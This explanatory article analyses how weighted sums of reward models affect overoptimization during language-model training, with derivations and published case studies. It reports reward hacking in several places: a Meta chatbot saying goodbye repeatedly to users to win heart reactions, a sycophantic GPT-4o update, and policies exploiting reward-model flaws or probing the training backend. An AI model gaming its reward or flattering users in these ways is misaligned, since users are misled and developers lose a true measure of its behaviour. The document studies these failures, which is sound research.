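# Weighted Sums of Learned Rewards and the Overoptimization of Each One

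## Weighted reward sums and overoptimization: the background

Developers train AI chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely. A good response has several qualities, so developers often compute several scores, multiply each by a weight and add the results. Each score measures its quality imperfectly, so if training optimizes a score hard enough, the score keeps rising while the quality stops improving and then declines. This is called overoptimization. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Experiments on overoptimization have mostly used a single score. Adding scores could delay the decline or hasten it.

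Take a chatbot whose developer wants helpful, safe and brief answers. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A reward model is a second model, trained on human or AI judgements, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. The developer trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and computes brevity with a formula based on length. These three numbers are the component rewards r_1, r_2 and r_3. With weights w_1, w_2 and w_3, the weighted sum (or linear scalarization) is

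R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3.

Suppose a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6, safety 0.3 and brevity 0.1. A long, thorough answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for brevity, for a weighted sum of 0.80. A short answer scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, for a sum of 0.78, so training favours the long one. If the developer doubles the weight on brevity, the sums become 0.82 and 0.87, and training favours the short one. The weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another, but they can only be interpreted together with the scales of the scores, because multiplying every brevity score by ten has the same effect as multiplying the brevity weight by ten.

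A weighted sum of rewards for different qualities is a composite reward. An ensemble instead combines several reward models that measure the same quality, in the hope that their errors cancel.

### Summed rewards in current practice

Mistral, a French AI company, published an explicit sum of rewards in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model, which it trained on mathematics and programming problems. A response in the wrong format scored 0 and was not graded further. A response in the required format earned 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer was correct and another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. It lost up to 0.1 if it approached or exceeded the maximum length.

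NVIDIA's recipes also add length terms to a main reward. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a reward model judged only the final answer, and the reasoning before it grew rapidly longer during training. NVIDIA added bonuses for shorter reasoning and shorter answers, each with its own coefficient, and centred the length adjustment so that it summed to zero across the responses to one prompt. Only high-quality responses could earn a bonus for concision. For a later model, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a reward that uses the mean of scores on separate rubrics (a weighted sum with equal weights) instead of one overall score, with a small penalty on reasoning length.

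*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes the same mixture of sums and overrides. The reward for tool use was the share of required criteria that the response met, minus a term for prohibited content. If the model tried to reach the backend of the training environment, the entire reward became −0.25. In another run, a response longer than 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) lost up to 0.25 if it did no better than its group's average.

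The published case closest to the helpful, safe and brief chatbot comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a "Love" reaction, shown as a heart emoji. Users did so for about 0.1% of messages. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on Love. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the Love rate rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively.

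The model also learned to raise its Love reward by saying goodbye. In the data behind that reward, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often gave one when closing a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and at the higher weight the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished talking. Whether this counts as overoptimization depends on the standard. Real Love reactions were still increasing at the highest weight, so the reward model had not yet failed at predicting them, but the reactions were no longer a reliable sign of a satisfying conversation. The experiment also differs from a strict sum because Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three tasks and no single response received all three scores.

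Many laboratories mix tasks in this way. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking (the exploitation of flaws in a reward) than training on them in stages. This result favours variety across prompts, which differs from giving one response several scores.

Adding a reward can also weaken the effect of an existing one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. In an early assessment, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also wrote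 that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour, but it did not disclose how it combines them. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, the episode does not show how much the added reward contributed.

### The training objective

A reward alone would draw the policy toward whatever responses score highest, however strange. Developers therefore commonly charge a price for moving away from the starting policy. The objective is to maximize

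expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_0),

where π is the policy in training, π_0 is the starting policy, and the expected reward is the average of R over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The number λ is the KL coefficient. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, call this the most common objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that train on models of human preference. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, writes that most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty.

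Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the policy from where it started. It is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. Suppose the starting policy answers half the time in bullet points and half the time in paragraphs, and training makes it always use paragraphs and changes nothing else. Every response it now gives is twice as probable as before, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). If the starting policy had used paragraphs only one time in a hundred, the divergence would be log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It is not a true distance, because swapping the two policies changes the answer. In the direction that RLHF uses, it grows most when the trained policy favors responses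 that the starting policy would almost never have written.

A reward model is also least reliable on those responses, because its training data usually come from policies close to the starting one. KL divergence from the starting policy is therefore a natural measure of both the amount of optimization and the risk that the reward model is wrong.

For a given reward, the objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(R/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Increasing a response's reward by λ makes it e (about 2.7) times more likely relative to the others. A smaller λ makes the policy favor high-reward responses more strongly and moves it further from the starting policy. A developer can instead set a KL budget, a maximum divergence K, and look for the highest reward within it. As long as the reward stays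 the same, choosing K is equivalent to choosing λ.

Some recent recipes drop the KL penalty. Mistral removed it from *Magistral* because the policy diverged substantially anyway and keeping a copy of the starting model for the calculation used computing power. The runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* had no KL term either. In such runs, the policy still diverges from the starting model, and the divergence can still be measured. How far it diverges depends partly on the length of training.

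Best-of-n sampling optimizes a reward without any training. The system draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For one random response, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, the probability density of u is n u^(n−1), and the divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1) E[log u]. The average of log u is −1/n, so if no two responses tie,

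KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d, its square root |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The last column shows the quantity that most of the research uses. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root d behaves more like an ordinary length.

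### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward

Detecting overoptimization requires measuring quality as the score rises, and collecting enough human judgements to do this is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of humans. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the true quality. The gold model labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold reward. The policy in the main experiments was a GPT-3-type model with 1.2 billion parameters. They optimized it with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning using PPO, a standard algorithm that limits the size of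 each update. They set λ to zero in most PPO runs.

One riddle from the experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what goes wrong. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 responses by the proxy was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30 was a remark about stirring liquid, with a higher proxy score of 0.65 but a gold score of −0.15. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, however, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of responses grew.

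Gao and colleagues found that two formulas described the average gold reward, counted from zero at the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly that improvement slows and then reverses.

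The peak of each curve lies where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β),

and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is its position.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when

log d = α/β − 1.

The height there is β times d. In both cases the position depends only on the ratio of α to β, so changing the units of gold reward does not move it.

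With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Halving β moves the peak to d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. Under the reinforcement learning law, the peak's position is exponential in α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, and halving β moves it to d = 20. A modest error in the fitted constants can therefore badly misplace the reinforcement learning peak, while the best-of-n peak is less sensitive.

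The best-of-n law has firmer support than the reinforcement learning law. Gao and colleagues chose both by trying out various formulas, but they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the curve well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong near the start. Rafailov and colleagues later studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. They used models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a summarization task, with GPT-4 as the judge. They found the same rise and fall, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted it about as well as the logarithmic formula did, so the rise and fall is better established than the logarithm.

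Several further results of the original study bear on where a peak lies:

- Larger proxies had smaller β, and hence later and higher peaks. Under reinforcement learning α hardly changed with the size of the proxy.
- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, whatever their size.
- A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, but the gold reward of both peaked at nearly the same divergence.
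- Reinforcement learning used up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so values of d are comparable only within one method.
- A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. Gold reward depended on the divergence that the policy reached and not on the λ that brought it there, though the researchers warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

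The experiment cannot detect any gap between the gold model and what people want. The gold and proxy models were both GPT-3-type models and may share blind spots that humans do not have.

### Why the curve rises and why it falls

Gao and colleagues interpreted the two constants using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways optimizing a measure can go wrong.

Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. Among responses with a high proxy score, some are good and some are lucky. On average the share of the proxy's gain that is real equals

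Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

If the error and the gold reward have equal variance, half of the apparent improvement is real. Gold reward still rises with proxy reward, but by less than the proxy indicates. The researchers connected this shortfall with α. Proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, so how far α falls below the proxy's slope can serve as a measure of selection on noise.

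A decline must have another cause, and the researchers attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of the proxy outside its training data. For example, longer responses may always be better within the training data, so a reward model trained on it gives them higher scores. Optimization then produces responses longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps but still raises the score. The researchers attributed most of β to this effect, which fits the finding that larger and presumably more robust proxies have smaller β.

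The two remaining kinds affect the curves less. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. The researchers expected the effect to look much like selection on noise. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the measure used to score it, which they thought their models were too weak to do. They cautioned that their laws might break down for more capable systems.

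This account of α and β is an interpretation. The experiments did not vary noise and out-of-distribution failure separately, and the argument for β is partly by elimination. Independent, well-behaved noise cannot bend the curve down, so something else must. Noise with a less well-behaved distribution could also bend it down.

Under this interpretation, if a developer retrains the reward model on fresh data k times during optimization, and α and β stay the same each time, the reinforcement learning law gains a term βd log k and the peak moves to k times its former distance. The fresh data correct the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its earlier training data, but by this calculation they don't reduce the noise in α. Gao and colleagues derived the extra term but did not test it.

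### How far a given amount of data can carry a policy

The 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

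that is, as the square root of whichever is smaller, the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the budget.

Their derivation treats optimization as picking one item from a pool. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible. This puts two limits on how much a policy can raise the average reward. If the policy stays within divergence K of one that doesn't depend on the rewards, the gain is at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt, and the data provide no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best of those 2pM. The largest of m normally distributed values exceeds their mean by about σ√(2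 log m), so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of both limits, even when the labels are noisy.

The formula implies that the budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the available improvement, while a larger one adds no further improvement and risks overoptimization. The formula also implies that more data brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but the square root of log M by only 1.4.

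In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, increasing the data by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, they optimized against every proxy by best-of-n and by reweighting the responses with the exponential formula given above. They recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached and fitted a straight line in √(log M) to the results from ten amounts of data.

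With error-free labels, the fit explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference, it explained between 94.7% and 96.3%. Lines in M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, however, a line in log M fitted equally well, and slightly better when labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better with error-free labels, by a small but statistically significant margin. The log M and √(log M) curves are close over this range of M, so the data are stronger evidence of slow growth than of its exact form.

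The constants are also unknown, so a developer cannot simply set K equal to log M. At n = 8,192 the KL divergence is about 8, and log M passes 8 at 3,000 comparisons, but the measured gains kept growing far beyond that. The experiments only selected among responses from a fixed policy and did not train one.

The two studies complement each other. The 2026 law limits how high the peak can be for a given amount of data, and it levels off where the data run out. In the theory behind it, the policy can optimize an ideal proxy that defaults to the average reward wherever the data provide no information, and gold reward never declines against such a proxy. Real reward models extrapolate further than the data justify, which causes the downward slope in the curves of Gao and colleagues.

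### What adding a reward could change

Each component of a composite reward has its own gold standard, training data and peak. If the helpfulness model learned from 300,000 comparisons and the safety model from 3,000, there is no reason to expect the two to fail at the same point. Training optimizes a single policy against both, so helpfulness can be past its peak while safety is still improving.

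Summing the rewards could move these peaks in either direction. When safety and brevity are added to helpfulness, part of the policy's movement goes into becoming safer and briefer, and less goes into exploiting flaws in the helpfulness model. That should push the helpfulness peak farther away. But optimizing for brevity may lead the policy to terse, unusual responses unlike those in the helpfulness model's training data, which would bring the peak nearer.

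The answer also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. If a developer adds a reward without changing λ or the old weights, the pressure on helpfulness stays the same and the new reward adds more, so the policy will usually move further from its starting point overall. Rescaling the weights to sum to one reduces the pressure on helpfulness. Fixing the KL budget makes all the rewards share it. The weights in Meta's experiment followed the first pattern, with helpfulness and safety staying at 0.7 and 0.3 while Love went from 0 to 0.3, or 23% of the new total. For a single reward, changing λ is equivalent to changing the KL budget, but they are no longer equivalent once the reward itself changes.

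Even when policies are compared at equal divergence d from the starting policy, a later peak can mean two things. For example, helpfulness might peak at d = 2 on its own and at d = 3 within a sum. The sum may have protected the policy, so that helpfulness reaches a higher level before it declines. Or a third of the divergence may have come from optimizing the other rewards, so that helpfulness reaches the same score, with the same flaws exploited, at a greater d. The question is therefore whether a component's gold reward peaks at a greater divergence when the sum includes other rewards, and whether that peak is higher.

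## How a weighted sum divides optimization pressure among its rewards

Whether a component's gold reward peaks sooner or later in a sum depends first on how much of the optimization goes into that component. For a policy that solves the training objective exactly, the answer follows from the exponential formula given earlier. For a prompt x and a response y, that formula is

π(y | x) = π_0(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

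where R is the weighted sum and Z(x) is the average of exp(R/λ) over the starting policy's responses to x. The proof is short. For any policy π′, the terms of the training objective rearrange to

λ log Z − λ × KL(π′ ‖ π).

KL divergence is never negative, so no π′ does better than π.

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, each reward multiplies the probability of a response by its own factor, exp(w_i r_i/λ). A long, thorough answer gets a large factor from helpfulness and a small one from brevity. How much helpfulness improves therefore depends on how helpful responses score on the other rewards.

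### The gain in each component

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived two exact results about this policy. For any one prompt, the expected value of R rises by

gain in R = λ × [KL(π ‖ π_0) + KL(π_0 ‖ π)].

The bracketed term is the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Since R is a weighted sum, its gain is the weighted sum of its components' gains. If all the weights are positive, some components can fall during training, but not all of them can.

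The other result covers any score s, whether or not s is part of R:

gain in s = Cov(s, exp(R/λ)/Z).

The covariance is over the starting policy's responses. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(R/λ)/Z, which has an average of one under the starting policy. The average of s after training is therefore the starting policy's average of the product of s and this multiplier. Subtracting the original average of s leaves the covariance. The average of s rises if the responses that training makes more likely tend to score higher on s. The score s can be a component reward, a component's gold reward, or a property that nobody rewards.

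Suppose that 40% of a chatbot's responses to some prompt are helpful but long, 40% are brief but unhelpful, 10% are both helpful and brief, and 10% are neither. Each quality is scored 1 or 0, so the correlation between them is −0.6. If a developer trains on helpfulness alone with λ = 1, every helpful response becomes 1.46 times as likely and every unhelpful one 0.54 times as likely. The helpful share rises from 50% to 73%, and the brief share falls from 50% to 36%, even though the reward doesn't penalize brevity. If the developer trains on the sum of the two scores instead, both shares rise to 61%. Adding brevity to the reward therefore cuts the gain in helpfulness by more than half, at almost the same KL divergence (0.111 nats for helpfulness alone and 0.109 for the sum).

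Both results hold separately for each prompt, so the relevant correlations are between rewards across responses to the same prompt. Two rewards can look strongly correlated in a pooled dataset because responses to easy prompts score high on both, yet conflict on every prompt.

Because the covariance formula involves only the starting policy, a developer can score a sample of that policy's responses with every component and calculate, before any training, how an ideal optimizer would move each component under any choice of weights. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their estimates of the gain typically converged with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. The estimates needed more responses when λ was small, because a few high-reward responses then dominate the average.

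The same identity holds for each step of ordinary training, even if the step is far from optimal. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this identity is a form of the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. They first trained a simple policy, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. They used GRPO, which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. With the same reward in every run, an unrewarded trait became more common when it correlated positively with the rewarded quality and less common when it correlated negatively.

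Soubki and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on correctness. They measured how much incorrect suggestions swayed the model's answers. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured change. Since the identity is exact, the experiment mainly tests whether samples can estimate the covariance accurately, and for a small model they could. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

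Optimizing a weighted sum pushes each reward according to its own weight, and also pushes it up or down through every other reward it correlates with.

### The correlation factor

The covariance formula becomes much simpler if the rewards follow a joint normal distribution under the starting policy. Take a single reward r with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Its density is proportional to exp(−r²/(2σ²)). Multiplying this by exp(r/λ) and completing the square gives, up to a constant,

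exp(−(r − σ²/λ)²/(2σ²)).

This is a normal distribution with the same spread, but its mean has risen by σ²/λ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal spread is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ², which here comes to σ²/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

gain = σ√(2 KL) = √2 σd.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the same formula as a special case of their result for R. The formula also fits Gao and colleagues' observation that proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d.

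Now let training optimize the sum R, whose standard deviation is σ_R. By the same argument, R rises by σ_R²/λ. In a joint normal distribution, each component r_i equals a constant, plus a slope times R, plus a remainder that is independent of R. The slope is Cov(r_i, R)/σ_R². Training changes probabilities only according to R, so it leaves the remainder alone, and r_i rises by the slope times the rise in R, which is Cov(r_i, R)/λ. Since the KL divergence is σ_R²/(2λ²), this equals

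gain in r_i = √2 σ_i d × Corr(r_i, R).

Optimizing r_i alone to the same distance would raise it by √2 σ_i d. So at a fixed KL divergence, each component's gain is its solo gain multiplied by its correlation with the weighted sum. The same is true of best-of-n at a given n, because choosing the response with the highest R also leaves the remainder unchanged.

For two rewards with equal variance, equal weights and correlation ρ, the covariance of either reward with their sum is σ²(1 + ρ), and the standard deviation of the sum is σ√(2(1 + ρ)). Dividing gives the factor

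√((1 + ρ)/2).

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each gets 0.71 of its solo gain. The factor rises to 0.95 with a correlation of 0.8 and falls to 0.5 with a correlation of −0.5. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between two rewards, so uncorrelated rewards are at right angles and their sum is at 45 degrees to each. The factor is 0.71 rather than one half because gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence, so half of a KL budget is enough for 71% of the gain.

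The formula also works reasonably well for the chatbot above, whose scores are far from normally distributed. With a correlation of −0.6, it predicts a factor of 0.45, and the exact calculation gives 0.46.

Unequal weights divide the budget less evenly than they appear to. Suppose helpfulness, safety and brevity have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, equal variances and no correlation. Their factors are 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15. For uncorrelated rewards, the square of each factor is that component's share of the KL divergence, so helpfulness accounts for 78%, safety 20% and brevity 2%. If the variances differ, the shares depend on each weight multiplied by that reward's standard deviation among responses to the same prompt.

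Optimizing a weighted sum can decrease a reward even when its weight is positive. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, brevity has a weight of 0.2 and their correlation is −0.5, the factors are 0.97 and −0.28. Responses become longer even though the developer rewards short ones. With two rewards of equal variance, the reward with the smaller weight decreases whenever the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger is less than the size of the negative correlation.

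The normal model describes moderate optimization, since real rewards usually have a maximum. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a finite set of responses, one of which has the highest weighted sum. As λ shrinks, the policy puts nearly all its probability on that response. Each reward then takes its value at that response, and the correlations between rewards across the other responses no longer matter. Gans also proves that if different weights favour a different response, a strongly optimized policy does worse by those weights than a system that keeps the starting policy and picks the best response once the weights are known. The proof assumes that the system can find this best response, which could take a great many samples.

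### Optimizing a component alone

One conclusion needs no normal distribution. At equal KL divergence, no objective raises a component's proxy score more than optimizing that component alone.

To prove it, choose a KL budget K, and let π_i be the policy that optimizes r_i alone with λ set so that its divergence is exactly K. Since π_i maximizes expected r_i minus λ times the divergence, any other policy π satisfies

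E_π[r_i] − λ KL(π ‖ π_0) ≤ E_{π_i}[r_i] − λK.

Moving the divergence of π to the right-hand side gives

E_π[r_i] ≤ E_{π_i}[r_i] − λ(K − KL(π ‖ π_0)).

If π stays within the budget, the last bracket is zero or positive, so π cannot have a higher expected r_i than π_i. This holds whether π comes from a weighted sum, a product of rewards or any other objective.

At a fixed KL divergence, adding rewards can slow the rise of a component's proxy score but cannot speed it up. The theorem does not cover the gold reward. Another component may contain information about helpfulness that the helpfulness model lacks, in which case optimizing the sum could raise true helpfulness more than optimizing the helpfulness model alone. Combining several models that measure the same quality relies on this possibility.

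The theorem also compares ideal policies, and actual training falls well short of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for a 1-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model responding to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, stayed close to the limit. PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization were substantially below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. An inefficient algorithm could therefore reach a higher helpfulness score when trained on a sum than when trained on helpfulness alone, at the same divergence, if the additional rewards made its training more efficient.

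### Fixed divergence and fixed λ

Developers who add a reward often leave λ unchanged and let the KL divergence grow. Suppose m uncorrelated rewards each have a variance of one and a weight of one. Each reward's covariance with the sum is then one, the same as its own variance, so it increases as much as it would if optimized alone. But the variance of the sum is m, so the KL divergence is m times as large as with a single reward.

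Other developers use weights that add up to one, as do *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) and the analysis by Gans. If m rewards are weighted equally, each weight is 1/m. At the same λ, each component's gain and the divergence are both 1/m of what they would be if that component were optimized alone.

Correlation changes these results considerably. If every pair of rewards has correlation ρ, each component's covariance with the unweighted sum is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, because the component itself contributes 1 and each of the others contributes ρ. The table gives general results for uncorrelated rewards and results for four rewards with a correlation of 0.5. Each value is a multiple of the component's value when optimized alone, and the last two rows make this comparison at the same λ.

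| What stays the same | Gain per reward, uncorrelated | KL, uncorrelated | Gain per reward, four rewards with ρ = 0.5 | KL, four rewards with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, with equal weights | 1/√m | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| λ, with weights of 1 | 1 | m | 2.5 | 10 |
| λ, with weights of 1/m | 1/m | 1/m | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The middle row is the clearest case of summation speeding up overoptimization. With four rewards, pairwise correlations of 0.5, weights of one and an unchanged λ, each reward gains 2.5 times as much as it would alone. The optimization pressure on the helpfulness model therefore more than doubles, which a developer who checks only its weight and λ would miss. Multiplying λ by 2.5 returns each reward to the gain it would have alone, but the KL divergence is then 1.6 times what it would be with a single reward at the original λ.

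Runs without a KL penalty, such as those described by Mistral and NVIDIA, have no λ to hold fixed. The amount of optimization depends on the number and size of the updates. Gao and colleagues point out that Adam, the algorithm they used to update the policy's parameters, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. Multiplying every weight by the same number should then make little difference, and adding a reward mostly changes the direction of each update. A run without a KL penalty is therefore probably closer to the first row of the table than to the second, although adding a reward can also change how quickly the policy moves.

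### How far the peaks move

One can combine the correlation factor with the scaling laws for gold reward by assuming that a component's gold reward depends only on how far its own proxy score has risen. This strong assumption implies that a given rise in the helpfulness model's score reflects the same degree of exploitation whether or not training was also improving safety.

Some evidence makes the assumption a reasonable starting point. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which add to the KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score. If safety and helpfulness are unrelated, the changes that improve safety should add to the KL divergence without raising either score for helpfulness.

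Let c be a component's correlation factor. When the policy has moved a distance d, the component's proxy score has risen as far as it would have at a distance cd if optimized alone. Its gold reward is therefore the solo curve evaluated at cd. For the best-of-n law this is

cd(α − βcd),

which peaks at d = α/(2βc). The peak is 1/c times as far away as before, and the KL divergence at the peak is 1/c² times as large. The same is true of the reinforcement learning law. For two uncorrelated rewards with equal variances and weights, c² is one half, so the KL divergence at the peak doubles. With a correlation of 0.8 it increases by only 11%, and with −0.5 it quadruples. For m uncorrelated rewards it is m times as large.

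In this model, summing rewards does not change the height of the peak, so it delays overoptimization to a larger total divergence but does not protect against it. Reaching the later peak can still take far more samples. In the earlier example with made-up constants, the best-of-n peak for a single reward was at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. Adding one uncorrelated reward moves the peak to 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples, and adding two moves it to 12 nats, or about 440,000.

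At fixed λ, adding rewards can make an existing reward reach its peak much sooner. Suppose a developer has tuned λ so that helpfulness, optimized alone, stops exactly at its peak. The developer then adds three rewards, each with a weight of one, without changing λ. If all four rewards have equal variances and pairwise correlations of 0.5, helpfulness is now 2.5 times as far along its curve. Under the quadratic law, its gold reward falls below its starting value by 1.25 times the height of the peak. Under the logarithmic law that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, it keeps about 21% of its peak gain. The two laws fit the existing data about equally well in some settings, but here they give opposite predictions about whether the policy improves on its starting point.

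### Conflicting rewards and shared flaws

The assumption about each component's own score is least plausible when rewards conflict. To raise two conflicting rewards together, the policy has to concentrate on responses that are rare under the starting policy. In the chatbot example, 10% of the original responses were both helpful and brief. Training on helpfulness alone raised that share to 15%, and training on the sum raised it to 25%, even though it improved helpfulness less. The helpfulness model's training data probably contained few such responses, so its scores for them are less reliable.

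An alternative assumption shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the improvement in gold reward depends on the component's own proxy score, as before, but the decline depends on the total distance from the starting policy. The best-of-n law then becomes

d(cα − βd).

The gold reward peaks at c times the solo distance, and its peak is c² times the solo height. With two uncorrelated rewards, the KL divergence at the peak and the best attainable gold reward are both half their solo values, whereas the previous assumption doubled the divergence. With a correlation of −0.5, the divergence at the peak is a quarter of the solo value instead of four times that value.

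Summation therefore delays overoptimization at a fixed divergence under one assumption but not the other. The two assumptions agree only when the rewards are almost perfectly correlated, because c is then close to one and adding a reward changes little. The truth may well lie between them and differ between pairs of rewards, so only measurements of joint peaks can show whether summation delays overoptimization.

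Another approach is to measure how well the sum correlates with the gold reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward by its correlation with the true reward under the starting policy's behaviour. In its traffic control example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes. By this definition, a weighted sum is usually a worse proxy for helpfulness than the helpfulness model alone. If that model has a correlation of 0.7 with true helpfulness, and the developer adds an equally weighted reward of the same variance that is uncorrelated with both, the sum's correlation with true helpfulness is only 0.49. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the method proposed in *Correlated Proxies* keeps the policy closer to its starting point when the correlation is weaker.

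In the joint normal model, however, any positive correlation between the proxy and gold rewards guarantees that the gold reward keeps rising. *Correlated Proxies* counts a policy as reward hacking if its true reward is below that of the starting policy. With a positive correlation, this can happen only if the relationship between the rewards changes as the policy moves away from the starting policy, or if the rewards are not jointly normal to begin with.

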